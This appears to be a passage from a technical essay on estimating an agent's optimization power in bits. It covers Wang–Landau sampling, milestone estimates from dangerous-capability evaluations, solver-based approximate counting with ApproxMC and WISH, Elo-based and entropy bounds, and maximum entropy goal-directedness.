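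The method uses a single random walk through both good and bad policies. Each result E has a weight W(E), and the walk moves from a policy with result E to one with result E′ with probability W(E′)/W(E), or always if this ratio is above 1. If the weights are inversely proportional to how common each result is, the walk spends equal time on every result, including the rare good ones.

The *Wang–Landau method* can find these weights, which are unknown in advance. It starts with equal weights and slightly lowers a result's weight each time the walk visits it, which pushes the walk towards results it has visited less often. The reductions get smaller as the visits even out. The evaluator then fixes the weights and makes a long new run. If H(E) is the number of visits to result E in that run, the number of policies with this result is proportional to H(E)/W(E).

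Kitajima and Kikuchi (2015), in *Numerous but Rare*, used both methods to count magic squares. A magic square of order n contains the numbers from 1 to n², arranged so that every row, every column and both diagonals have the same sum. They measured how far an arrangement was from being magic by adding up the errors in these sums, a total that is zero only for a magic square. Their random walk swapped two consecutive numbers at a time, such as 17 and 18, which changes the total by at most 6. A random arrangement of order 30 has a total of around 70,000, so the walk needs many small steps to reach a magic square.

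For order 30, they made 40 runs of 1.1 trillion steps each. They also made one run four times as long to check the weights, and the number of visits to each result stayed between 0.93 and 1.01 times the average. They estimated that there are 6.56 × 10^2056 magic squares of this size, not counting rotations and reflections. The probability that a random arrangement is magic is 7.78 × 10^−213, or 705 bits. Three standard errors are 4.5 per cent of the estimate, which is less than 0.1 bits.

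| Order | Estimated number of magic squares | Exact number | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 879.95 | 880 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 2.7534 × 10^8 | 275,305,224 | 52.6 |
| 6 | 1.77543 × 10^19 | 17,753,889,197,660,635,632 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 2.414 × 10^110 | unknown | 155.1 |
| 20 | 1.773 × 10^744 | unknown | 410.8 |
| 30 | 6.56 × 10^2056 | unknown | 704.6 |

Order 6 is a particularly good test because nobody knew the exact number when the estimates were made. Hidetoshi Mino found it in 2024, according to *Number of magic squares of order n*, an entry in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The estimate from nine years earlier was off by about 0.002 per cent, and Pinn and Wieczerkowski's 1998 estimate was off by 0.05 per cent, both within their stated errors.

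The evidence is weaker for larger squares. Walter Trump had estimated the numbers up to order 20 with a different random method. The two sets of estimates agree up to order 17, but Kitajima and Kikuchi's is about 5 per cent higher for order 18 and 3 per cent higher for order 19, more than the stated errors allow. They defend their figures by citing Trump's remark that the true numbers might be smaller than his estimates, but as printed, this remark counts against them because their figures are larger. The difference is less than 0.1 bits, so it hardly matters for a score. However, as *Expand and Contract* (2013) points out, their method has no guarantee of how long it must run or how evenly it samples.

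A problem closer to chess is the design of gene networks, in which genes switch each other on and off. *Emergence of cooperative bistability and robustness of gene regulatory networks* uses multicanonical sampling to collect random networks at every level of fitness, because simple random sampling would rarely find the fittest. For chess, fitness could be the number of points a policy earns in a fixed set of 1,000 games. One long sampling run would then provide the score of every player who had played the same games.

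Magic squares have a finely graded and exactly known result, and every change to them is small. Chess policies have neither advantage, so the walk might need far more steps to achieve the same accuracy. The walk can also visit every result equally often without finding every kind of policy that produces it. Returning to random play many times and climbing again helps, since each climb may take a different route. An evaluator should count these round trips, because a run with only one or two provides little evidence.

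### When stages are measured separately

Researchers have used a simpler form of staging to estimate how often an AI agent would complete a task it almost never completes. Here p is the agent's success rate, and each sample is one attempt. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) proposed the *milestone method*, which divides the task into steps, measures the agent's success rate on each step separately and multiplies the rates together. In the paper's tests, a human prepared the starting state for each step, as though the agent had completed the earlier ones.

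*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines one of Phuong and colleagues' results. The "Implement paper" task had four milestones, and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 model each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. From each version's 40 failures, Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation to derive a 97.5 per cent upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. If the 40 failures had been attempts at the whole task, the same kind of calculation would give a bound of only about 1 in 12.

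The stronger bound depends on the agent having to pass all four milestones. It also depends on the starting assumption that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for each milestone, independently of the others. Before any test, these assumptions already put the average chance of completing the task at 1 in 16, compared with 1 in 2 if the task is treated as a single step.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method's accuracy on ten tasks that agents complete often enough to measure the success rate directly. They used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5 for the easier ones. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and tested each milestone 100 times. Each milestone started from a randomly chosen attempt that had passed the previous one, which is closer to true splitting than starting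 from a human's solution.

When an attempt counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the success rate was outside the method's 97.5 per cent interval for one of the ten tasks. When any attempt that ended with the right answer counted as successful, the rate was outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method's estimate was too low in all seven.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Measured success rate | Score too high by (bits) |
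|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a script | 2 | 0.1% | 3% | 4.9 |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 5 | 39% | 79% | 1.0 |
| Calculate freon volumes | 2 | 56% | 91% | 0.7 |
| Analyse food sales | 2 | 77% | 95% | 0.3 |
| Repeatedly double a number | 8 | 95% | 96% | 0.0 |

The count of seven slightly overstates the problem. For two of the tasks, the measured rate was less than 2 percentage points outside the interval, and a rate based on 100 attempts typically has an error of about 4 points. The 4.9-bit gap in the table also comes from only three successes. But the gaps for the folder puzzles and the freon calculation are too large to be due to chance.

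Højmark and colleagues explain that the milestones describe only one route to the answer. An agent can still succeed if it skips a step or recovers from a mistake, but the product of the milestone rates doesn't include these attempts. They chose tasks with a natural order, and they expect this bias to be worse for tasks with many possible starting points, such as debugging a large program.

Starting from a human's solution can cause a further error. The product formula needs the success rate from states that the agent itself reaches, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* warns that prepared states may differ from these. In the chess model, suppose an evaluator measures the last 20 moves from positions that a grandmaster reached, where ten moves are sound at each turn instead of three. The second half then contributes 36 bits instead of 71, which lowers the total score from 142 bits to 107. This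 error makes success look more likely, while leaving out routes makes it look less likely, so an evaluator can't assume that a separately staged estimate is conservative.

Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method, in which an expert chooses among several next steps suggested by the model. Each time the expert picks the i-th most likely suggestion, the method divides the estimated chance of success by i(i + 1). Højmark and colleagues point out that this halves the estimate even when the expert takes the model's first choice. In the doubling task, the method estimated a 96 per cent success rate as 0.4 per cent, which is what eight halvings would give.

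Højmark and colleagues prove that milestones make the estimate less variable. If a task has four milestones with a 10 per cent success rate each, 100 tests per milestone give a relative error of about 60 per cent, compared with about 1,000 per cent for 100 attempts at the whole task. An evaluator can keep most of this gain without the bias by using the milestones only to decide which attempts to copy. Under Kahn and Harris's rule, a particle that never enters an important region continues with its full weight. Similarly, an agent that misses a milestone could continue uncopied, and its success would count in full if it still found the answer.

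## Counting good choices with a solver and random constraints

A *solver* is a program that finds a choice meeting a given standard or proves that none exists. With one, an evaluator can measure the size of the good set without sampling choices. The evaluator discards a random half of the choices, uses the solver to check whether any good ones remain, and repeats until none do. The larger the good set, the more halvings this takes.

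To estimate how many choices are good, the evaluator writes each choice as a string of n bits and repeatedly halves the space with random *parity constraints*. For each constraint, the evaluator tosses a coin for every bit to decide whether to include it, then tosses once more to decide whether the included bits must contain an even or an odd number of 1s. If at least one good choice usually survives m constraints but no more, about 2^m of the 2^n choices are good, and the score is n − m bits.

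Suppose the choices are 64 bits long, and the solver usually finds a survivor with up to 24 constraints but not with 25. The good set then has about 2^24 members, or 17 million, and the score is about 40 bits. Plain sampling would need about a trillion draws to find one good choice.

This calculation assumes that every string is a valid choice and equally likely. If some strings aren't valid, the evaluator replaces n with the base-two logarithm of the number of valid strings. If the base distribution isn't uniform, each string can represent the coin tosses that a program uses to draw a choice, and the evaluator counts the strings that lead to a good choice.

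### Why parity constraints work

Fixing one bit at a time would also halve the space, but it might not halve the good set. If every good choice starts with a 1, requiring the first bit to be 0 removes them all. A parity constraint depends on about half of the bits, so the good choices are unlikely to all satisfy it or all violate it.

The last coin toss gives every good choice an even chance of surviving. Any two choices survive or fail independently, because they differ in at least one bit and the toss that includes or excludes that bit determines whether they have the same parity. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) identifies this independence as the crucial fact behind the method.

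Independence between pairs is enough to control the error. If μ is the average number of survivors, the variance is at most μ. It follows that at least one choice survives with a probability of at least μ/(1 + μ) and at most μ. For a good set of exactly 2^24 choices, this gives:

| Constraints | Average number of survivors | Probability that any survive |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 8 | at least 89% |
| 23 | 2 | at least 67% |
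| 24 | 1 | at least 50% |
| 25 | 1/2 | 33% to 50% |
| 27 | 1/8 | 11% to 12.5% |

One trial can easily give the wrong answer, so the evaluator repeats it with new constraints and takes the majority result. With 11 trials, the majority is wrong at 21 or 27 constraints about once in 1,000 times. The evaluator can use binary search instead of testing every number of constraints, which takes six or seven steps, or about 70 solver calls.

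Asking for more than one survivor makes the estimate more precise. In the lecture notes *Counting Problems*, Trevisan (2010) tests whether a set has at least 2^(k+1) members or fewer than 2^k by adding k − 5 constraints and asking whether about 48 or more members survive. The larger set leaves at least 64 on average and the smaller one fewer than 32, so each trial is right at least three quarters of the time. Repeating this for different values of k gives the size to within a factor of 2, or 1 bit. The evaluator can reduce the error further by joining ten independent copies of the problem into one. This multiplies the score by ten, so an error of 1 bit in the combined score is 0.1 bits per copy, but the solver has to handle ten times as many variables.

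### What the theory guarantees

*NP* is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, such as Sudoku on grids of any size. *The Complexity of Approximate Counting (Preliminary Version)* (Stockmeyer, 1983) builds on a hashing technique by Michael Sipser to show how well one can estimate the number of solutions to such a problem. According to *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005), a review of Stockmeyer's work, a randomized algorithm with access to a solver for NP problems can, with high probability, estimate this number to within any chosen percentage. The work grows only as a power of the problem's size and of the accuracy required. Exact counting appears much harder, because a program that could do it could also solve every problem in a hierarchy of classes above NP.

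*Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) shows that an evaluator who can estimate the number of good choices can also draw one at random. The evaluator estimates how many good choices start with 0 and how many start with 1, picks the first bit in that proportion, and continues with the next bit.

Random good choices can also be used to estimate the size of the good set. The evaluator notes what share of them have the more common first bit, fixes that bit, draws new good choices that start with it, and repeats this for each later bit. After the last bit only one choice is left, and the evaluator estimates the size of the good set as 1 divided by the product of the shares. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998), in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, later showed that an NP solver is enough to draw solutions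 with exactly equal probability. Earlier work had used the same solver to achieve only almost equal probability. For a uniform base distribution, such a generator would be the ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling.

### Counting the survivors with ApproxMC

No computer has a solver that handles every NP problem quickly, but SAT solvers do well on many practical ones. A SAT solver looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a logical formula. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013), in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*, used one to build ApproxMC, which they describe as the first program to count the solutions of large formulas with a guarantee on both accuracy and confidence. To get within a factor of 1.75 of the true count with 90 per cent confidence, it works as follows:

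1. Ask the solver for up to 55 solutions. If there are 54 or fewer, report the exact number.
2. Otherwise, add random parity constraints, using one more each time, until between 1 and 54 solutions survive.
3. Multiply the number of survivors by 2^m, where m is the number of constraints.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 41 runs, and take the median of the results.

In the 64-bit example, a run would typically stop at 19 constraints. If 30 good choices survive, the estimate is 30 × 2^19, or 15.7 million, and the score is 40.1 bits. The proof guarantees that each run has a better than 60 per cent chance of being within the tolerance, a factor of 1.75 (0.8 bits). Taking the median of 41 runs raises this chance to 90 per cent.

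Chakraborty and colleagues tested ApproxMC on more than 200 formulas, with between 32 and 229,100 variables, from areas such as logistics, plan recognition and circuit design. Given 20 hours per formula, it succeeded on some with up to 33,000 variables. An exact counter could solve 95 of the formulas, and on all 95 ApproxMC's estimate was within the guaranteed factor of the exact count. These separate checks are better evidence than the overall error of about 4 per cent, which is the sum of the errors divided by the sum of the counts and is therefore dominated by the formulas with the most solutions.

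*Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) reports that ApproxMC can handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Many of the variables in such a formula may only serve to express the test. If the bits of the choice determine all the other variables, the parity constraints need to involve only those bits. *On Lower Bounding Minimal Model Count* (2024) calls such a set of bits an independent support.

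Long parity constraints are a major cause of slow runs. *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) describes them as fundamentally difficult for resolution, a standard form of logical proof. CryptoMiniSat, the solver that ApproxMC uses, therefore treats them as simultaneous equations and simplifies them by Gaussian elimination, according to *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025). *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (2020) instead includes fewer bits in each constraint, in a way that speeds up counting and keeps strong guarantees.

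Shortening the constraints without such an analysis is risky because similar choices then tend to survive or fail together. Each choice still has an even chance of passing each constraint, so the average number of survivors is correct and repeated survival still shows that the good set is large. However, chance can eliminate all the good choices early much more often.

The fifth version of ApproxMC adopted sparse constraints, according to *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025). The seventh version runs faster than the sixth, but its guarantee holds only for tolerances wider than a factor of 2, so an estimate of optimization power could be off by slightly more than 1 bit.

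### Finding the best survivor with WISH

ApproxMC needs a fixed standard, but WISH (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2013, *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality*) can handle every standard at once. Its solver searches for the best choice that satisfies the random constraints, rather than any choice that meets a given standard. For each number of constraints i from 0 to n, WISH repeats this search with new constraints and records the median utility of the best choices found. This median approximates the utility of the 2^i-th best choice in the whole space.

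To score an agent, the evaluator raises i for as long as the median is at least the agent's utility. If the median first falls below that utility at 25 constraints in a 64-bit problem, the score is about 40 bits. Ermon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this method gives the size of the good set to within a factor of 8, or 3 bits. The evaluator can use the same runs to score any number of agents on the task.

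WISH was designed to add up the weights of all the choices, so it can handle base distributions that aren't uniform. Its estimate is guaranteed to be within a factor of 16, or 4 bits, of the true sum. Ermon and colleagues applied it to a physics model with up to 60 two-valued variables, which means adding up as many as 2^60 weights. On a cluster with 642 processor cores, every search finished within its eight-hour limit. They could check the results by brute force only up to 25 variables, where the estimates were very close to the true values.

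With the proof's conservative constants, the guarantee requires about 150,000 searches for 64 bits and 90 per cent confidence. *Towards Efficient Discrete Integration via Adaptive Quantile Queries* (2019) presents a successor, AdaWISH, which gives the same guarantee for weighted sums with far fewer searches.

### When the solver fails to find a survivor

A *complete* solver eventually either finds a survivor or proves that there is none. A *heuristic* solver, such as a program that keeps improving a random guess, may find a survivor, but if it doesn't, one may still exist. The same is true of a complete solver that runs out of time.

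With a heuristic solver, an evaluator can put an upper bound on the score but not a lower one. Suppose the solver finds a survivor in each of ten trials with 20 constraints on 64-bit choices. If the good set had fewer than 2^19 members, each trial would have less than an even chance of leaving a survivor, and the chance of all ten doing so would be less than 1 in 1,024. The evaluator can therefore be 99.9 per cent confident that the score is at most 45 bits. This bound doesn't depend on the quality of the solver, because anyone can check that a survivor is good and meets the constraints.

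A lower bound on the score requires proof that no good choices survived the constraints. Suppose a complete solver proves this in each of three trials with 28 random constraints. If there were 2^31 or more good choices, at least eight would survive each trial on average, and the chance of no survivors in all three trials would be at most 1 in 729. The score is therefore at least 33 bits, with more than 99 per cent confidence. If a heuristic solver merely failed to find survivors in the three trials, that would not give a lower bound.

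Ermon and colleagues ran into this problem when they used WISH to count completed Sudoku grids. Another team had already found the exact number, about 6.67 × 10^21. Ermon and colleagues fixed the top-left block, which leaves about 2^54 grids, and used a SAT solver with a time limit. The solver found a valid grid in 60 per cent of trials with 52 constraints and 45 per cent with 53. They concluded that there are at least 1.63 × 10^21 grids in total, about a quarter of the true number.

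The solver probably missed some survivors. With 52 constraints, about four grids should survive on average, so at least one should survive in at least 80 per cent of trials. If a random choice means filling each of the 81 cells with a random digit, the exact score for a valid grid is 184 bits, and the estimate is 186. The error is in the expected direction, since missed survivors make the good set look too small and the score too high.

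Chakraborty and colleagues recommend trying an exact counter with a short time limit first, then ApproxMC with a longer limit if that fails, and only then programs that give bounds without a guaranteed accuracy.

### From timetables to chess

These methods suit tasks where a choice is a short string and a simple formula can test it. Suppose an agent assigns 30 exams to eight time slots and tries to minimize the number of students with two exams at once. Each exam's slot takes 3 bits to specify, so a timetable takes 90 bits. The formula accepts any timetable with no more clashes than the agent's. If no accepted timetables remain after about 35 random constraints, the agent scores about 90 − 35 = 55 bits. An evaluator can treat a delivery plan in the same way, provided the formula can express the effects of each action.

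A full chess policy is far too long to write down as a string, and testing it would mean playing out all its possible games against the opponents. Requiring a strategy to beat every opponent adds another problem, because we must then determine whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another good move, and so on. An NP problem only requires determining whether some solution exists. Fortnow reports that finding the winner in checkers on boards of any size provably takes exponential time, so an efficient method for NP problems would not be enough.

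Against one deterministic program, a policy amounts to a single sequence of moves, which anyone can check by replaying the game. In the 40-move chess model, 3^40 of the 35^40 possible sequences hold the position. After about 63 random constraints, none of the sequences that hold the position would remain. Subtracting 63 from log2(35^40), which is about 205, gives the correct score of 142 bits.

But a formula for a real game would have to reproduce every step of the opponent's calculations. An engine that examines a million positions per move would examine 40 million in a 40-move game. At 1,000 logical steps per position, the formula would need 40 billion variables, far more than the hundreds of thousands that ApproxMC has handled. A short endgame against an opponent with a very simple rule for choosing moves might be feasible.

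### Does it take an optimizer to measure one?

These results partly support levin's idea that only someone about as smart as an agent can measure it. A solver is enough for approximate counting, and for some problems nothing weaker is enough. Stockmeyer noted that anyone who can estimate the number of solutions to a logical formula can tell whether it has any, which is NP-hard.

The agent has already supplied one good choice, so the evaluator knows that the good set isn't empty, but estimating its size is still hard. Any hard puzzle can be turned into an example by attaching 20 bits whose values don't matter and adding one easy choice that also counts as good. The good set then contains only the easy choice if the puzzle has no solution, and more than a million choices if it has one. Anyone who can reliably score an agent that makes the easy choice, even with an error of several bits, can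 therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

This argument is about a method that works for every puzzle, and a particular measurement can be much easier. If we know that exactly one of a million combinations opens a lock, we can credit someone who opens it with about 20 bits of optimization even if we can't open it ourselves. Some classes of problems don't need an NP solver either. Fortnow describes an efficient way to use a random walk to estimate how many ways two groups can be paired up when only some pairs are allowed. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (2026) uses random sampling to estimate how many choices meet every requirement on at least one of several lists.

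Measuring an agent's optimization power can also be harder than performing its task. If every requirement in a formula involves at most two variables, a computer can find a solution quickly, but Trevisan notes that even estimating the number of solutions is NP-hard. Finding a loop in a network of one-way streets is also easy, but *Complexity of Counting* shows that counting the loops would reveal whether one of them visits every junction exactly once, a problem with no known efficient solution. The agent can return any loop it finds, but an evaluator needs the count to score it, so being able to do the agent's task isn't enough.

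## Bounding the score from ratings, extra search and entropy

A solver needs a formula for the opponent's play, and a chess engine is far too complicated to describe with one. But chess players have ratings, and an engine can search further than usual or vary its moves with known probabilities. An evaluator can use some of this information to put upper and lower bounds on the score.

### What extra search reveals

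Besides sampling with a stronger player, levin suggested a second way to score a chess program. Some programs choose moves by estimating the value of the resulting positions. An evaluator could add Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations before each move, to such a program, measure how much it improves, and infer its score from the gain. levin had an intuition that this was worth trying, but no explanation of how it could work. Presumably, a program that already plays well would gain less from the added search.

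To convert the gain into bits, the evaluator would need to know how many random policies a given amount of search is equivalent to. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. Since the best of k random choices scores about log2 k bits plus a constant, each doubling of computing power in this model adds one bit.

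Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect their own sides of the board. A model trained with twice as much computing power as its opponent won roughly two thirds of the time, much as in the toy model. Jones regarded this agreement as a coincidence unless other games showed it too. In the toy model, the odds of winning grow in proportion to computing power, but *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) calculates from Jones's data that in Hex they grow roughly as computing power raised to the power of 1.3.

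Chess fits the toy model much less well than Hex does. On the Elo scale, odds of two to one correspond to a lead of 120 points. In Hex, Jones found that ten times as much training was worth about 500 points and could replace about 15 times as much search during play, so doubling the search was worth about 130 points. According to *The New Chess World Champion*, chess programmers once thought doubling an engine's speed added 50 points, and later put the figure closer to 30.

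Even a perfect match would not give a score against random policies, because training does more than sample policies at random and keep the best. Jones's largest runs, on a 9 × 9 board, used about 10^17 arithmetic operations. If each operation had tested a complete random policy, the best would score only about 57 bits. A training run builds on what it has already learned, so it could find far rarer policies.

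The gain from search may not even be enough to tell which of two players is better. In Jones's experiments, the strength of a trained model followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew from 1 to 512 positions per move, so a player that gains little could be near the top or the bottom of the curve. Ferreira (2013) had the chess engine Houdini play 24,000 games against itself at search depths of 6 to 20 plies (a ply is one move by one side) and fitted a straight line with a slope of 66.3 Elo points per ply. If the gain were really the same at every depth, it could not be used to estimate how strong the player was to begin with.

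levin's idea would need calibration. An evaluator could take a very small Hex board, score players of different strengths in bits by splitting or with a solver, and record how much each gains from extra search. The next step would be to check whether the same relationship holds on a slightly larger board. There is some reason for optimism, since Jones could predict the relationship between computing power and ratings on large boards from small ones. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) also extrapolated his search curves accurately. But both results concern ratings, and the link from ratings to bits is the missing part.

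### A ladder of opponents

The Elo system predicts that a player rated Δ points above its opponent has odds of 10^(Δ/400) to 1 in its favour, with a draw counting as half a win for each side. A 400-point lead therefore means odds of ten to one, or 3.32 bits.

Ratings can measure gaps that are too large to measure in direct matches. Suppose eleven players form a ladder, each rated 400 points above the next. According to the formula, the bottom player would score about one point in ten billion games against the top player, but it would score one point in 11 games against the player just above it. With 1,000 games between each pair of neighbours, the typical error is 0.16 bits per step, or 0.5 bits for the whole ladder, which spans 33 bits.

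Splitting, like the ladder, multiplies factors that are large enough to measure. Its factors are conditional probabilities, so their product is exact, whereas odds against different opponents multiply only if the Elo model is right. A participant in the online discussion *chess elo of random play* gives a simple game in which the model is wrong. Each player draws a number from their own bell curve, and the higher number wins. If the curves are equally wide and each player on the ladder again scores one point in 11 against the next, the bottom player has about one chance in 2^134 of beating the top one. The ladder's answer of 33 bits would be about 100 bits too low, even though its statistical error is small.

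Another participant imagines an engine that tosses a coin before each game to decide whether to play like Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, or as badly as possible. This engine would score about 50 per cent against almost anyone, so its rating would match its opponents'. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as an extreme case where Elo ratings can be entirely uninformative.

### From random play to perfect play

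The assumptions behind the 40-move chess model also give an estimate of the distance between random and perfect play. Suppose that chess is a draw with perfect play, and that at least one of 35 legal moves keeps the draw in each of 40 positions. A random player then holds with probability at least (1/35)^40 and earns half a point for it, so its expected score against a perfect player is at least 8.6 × 10^−63. The Elo gap is therefore at most

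400 × log10(1/(8.6 × 10^−63)) ≈ 24,800 points.

A figure of 24,520 that circulates online comes from rounding (1/35)^40 to 10^−61. The gap is about 17,200 points with three sound moves instead of one, and about 39,600 with one sound move and games of 64 moves.

Placing perfect play on the usual scale also requires a rating for random play. *chess elo of random play* gives 477, based on a tournament of odd chess algorithms and versions of Stockfish that made some of their moves at random. Perfect play would then be rated at most 25,300.

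Comparing perfect play with an intermediate player lowers this limit considerably. Suppose a "sensible" player picks at random among three reasonable moves, one of which holds. By the same calculation, this player is at most 7,750 points below perfect play. Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating of 2882 is the highest in history, is almost certainly stronger than the sensible player, so perfect play is at most about 10,600. Extending Ferreira's line from 20 plies to 80, the length of a 40-move game, gives an even lower figure.

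| Method | Rating of perfect play | Odds against a random player (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One sound move in 35 | at most 25,300 | 206 |
| One sound move in three, compared with Carlsen | at most 10,600 | 84 |
| 66.3 points per ply of search | about 6,900 | 53 |

The last column uses the rating of 477, which is doubtful. In Leisner's forum thread *"random mover" chess programs*, one participant reported that a random player has a rating of 210 on a public list of engines. Another explained that it had drawn 64 games, mostly because of flaws in its opponents, several of which could not checkmate even with an overwhelming advantage. H. G. Muller, who writes chess engines, thought that even the weakest engines that search are too far ahead of those that don't for ratings to be meaningful. Weak engines often crash, which loses them the game however weak their opponent is. Another participant guessed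 that random engines lose more than 999,999 games in a million even against the weakest engines, which would mean a gap of at least 2,400 points.

Perfect play is also ambiguous, because a player that never turns a draw into a loss can still choose among all the moves that keep the draw. If it chooses at random, it will often drift into poor positions that it can only just hold, and strong engines will have little trouble drawing against it. Its rating might then be only slightly above theirs. A second player that used Stockfish to choose among the same moves would be just as perfect in theory but would probably win much more often. A third player, designed to exploit Stockfish's weaknesses, might beat Stockfish more often than either of them and still lose to both. Ranking policies by their results against a specified set of opponents avoids this ambiguity.

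### From odds to a share of policies

Even accurate odds equal the share of good policies only when there is a single, deterministic opponent. Against a field of opponents, they measure the average success of random play, not the share of policies that do as well as the agent.

The odds do give a lower bound. Let a be a random player's average result against the field, and let s be the agent's. The average result of all the policies in the base distribution is also a. If a share p of them score at least s, these policies alone contribute at least ps to the average, so ps can't exceed a. Therefore

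optimization power ≥ log2(s/a).

This is Markov's inequality again. For example, suppose the agent scores 50 per cent against engines rated 3,600. If random play performs at a rating of 477 against these engines, it scores about 1.6 × 10^−8 on average, and the agent's optimization power is at least 25 bits. If random play does worse than its rating predicts, which seems likely, the bound is higher.

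The bound is exact if every policy that does at least as well as the agent gets exactly the agent's result and all the others get zero. This happens when the agent holds against a single fixed opponent. The bound is very loose for the agent in an earlier example that wins 600 of 1,000 games when random play wins half. Its score is 33 bits, but the bound is only log2(0.6/0.5), or about 0.26 bits.

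### An upper bound from varied play

An evaluator can find an upper bound by using a player that varies its moves but always meets the agent's standard. The more varied its play, the larger the good set must be.

Suppose this player draws its policies from a distribution g, and let f be the base distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

D(g‖f) = average of log2 [ g(x) / f(x) ],

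where the average is over policies x drawn from g. (In importance sampling, the divergence that set the number of draws compared different distributions and averaged over random good policies.) If every policy that the player draws is good, then

D(g‖f) = log2(1/p) + D(g‖f_A),

where f_A is the base distribution restricted to the good set. The last term is never negative, so the player's divergence from random play is at least as large as the optimization power. If the base distribution is uniform over n policies, D(g‖f) is log2 n minus the entropy of g, which measures in bits how varied the player's policies are.

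The divergence has to cover whole policies. Against one deterministic opponent, the evaluator can sum log2(35 × the probability of the chosen move) over the moves of each game and average the sums over many games. Against a field of opponents, the total must count each distinct position across all the test games once. In the earlier example of a thousand separate games, using only the moves of one game would give 142 bits instead of 142,000.

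In the 40-move chess model, a player that chooses evenly among all three sound moves has a divergence of 40 × log2(35/3), or 142 bits, which is the exact score. If it chooses evenly between only two of them, the bound rises to 40 × log2(35/2), or 165 bits. A player that never varies gives a bound of 205 bits. Importance sampling with a player that never used the third move also gave 165 bits, which is wrong as an estimate of the score but correct as an upper bound.

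A player that sometimes fails can be used too, because the evaluator can discard the failures. The remaining games are those of a player that always succeeds. If q is the success rate and w is a game's importance weight, this player's divergence is

log2(1/q) + average of log2(1/w) over the successful games.

Importance sampling averages the weights and then takes the logarithm. The entropy bound takes the logarithms first, so a few enormous weights can't dominate it. For the earlier proposal that gives two of the sound moves 44.5 per cent each and the third 1 per cent, the entropy bound is 162 bits, and 148 successful games are enough to measure it to within about 0.3 bits. Importance sampling would need about 10^17 games to converge to the correct 142 bits.

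However, the entropy bound is never lower than the importance-sampling estimate from the same games. That estimate is typically about 155 bits here and is unlikely to be much too low, so the entropy bound is most useful as a stable figure to compare with it. A large gap between the two means the weights are very unequal.

### The least departure from random play

The lower bound on the score is D*, the smallest divergence from random play among the policy distributions of all players that meet the agent's standard on average. One such player draws random policies from the good set. It always meets the standard, and its divergence is exactly log2(1/p), which is the score, so D* can't be larger than the score.

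If the agent does better than the average random policy, the closest player draws each policy with a probability proportional to f(x)exp(βu(x)). Here u(x) is the policy's utility, and β is a positive number that makes the average utility equal the agent's. The least divergence is

D* = max over β ≥ 0 of [βs − ln E(exp(βu))] / ln 2,

where s is the agent's utility and E is an average over the base distribution. Any other non-negative β also gives a valid lower bound, though a weaker one.

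To test this on the number game, suppose the agent picks 8 in every round. Of all players whose picks average 8, the one closest to random picks 10 about 31 per cent of the time and picks each lower number about 0.69 times as often as the number above it. Its choices have an entropy of 2.72 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for random picks, so D* is 0.60 bits per round.

Varied play gives an upper bound for the same game. A player that picks 8, 9 or 10 with equal probability always meets the standard and has a divergence of 1.74 bits per round.

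| Rounds | Lower bound (bits) | Score (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 2.99 | 5.06 | 8.68 |
| 100 | 59.7 | about 64 | 174 |

The upper bound becomes looser because this player never offsets a low number with a 10. The difference between the score and the lower bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so in the long run the score grows at the same rate as the lower bound, 0.60 bits per round. This is why the bits per round in the repeated game fall towards 0.60 rather than zero.

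For the agent that wins 600 of a thousand games, D* is 29 bits, much closer to the true 33 bits than the 0.26 bits from average results. Average results can also give the higher bound. Suppose one policy in a trillion wins every game, another one in a trillion wins half of them, and the rest win none. An agent that wins half its games scores 38.9 bits. Average results give a lower bound of 38.3 bits, but D* is only 18.9, because a player can win half its games on average by drawing a perfect policy half the time and a random one otherwise. An evaluator can calculate both lower bounds and use the higher one.

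### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar calculation to measure how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a particular goal. The measure, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

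For every expected utility that a policy could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then choose the one that best predicts the system's actions and compare it with a uniform guess:

MEG = average of Σ [ ln π*(action) − ln(1/number of possible actions) ],

where π* is the chosen policy, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average is over what happens when the system acts. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits.

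In the first example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. If it always does so, its MEG is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

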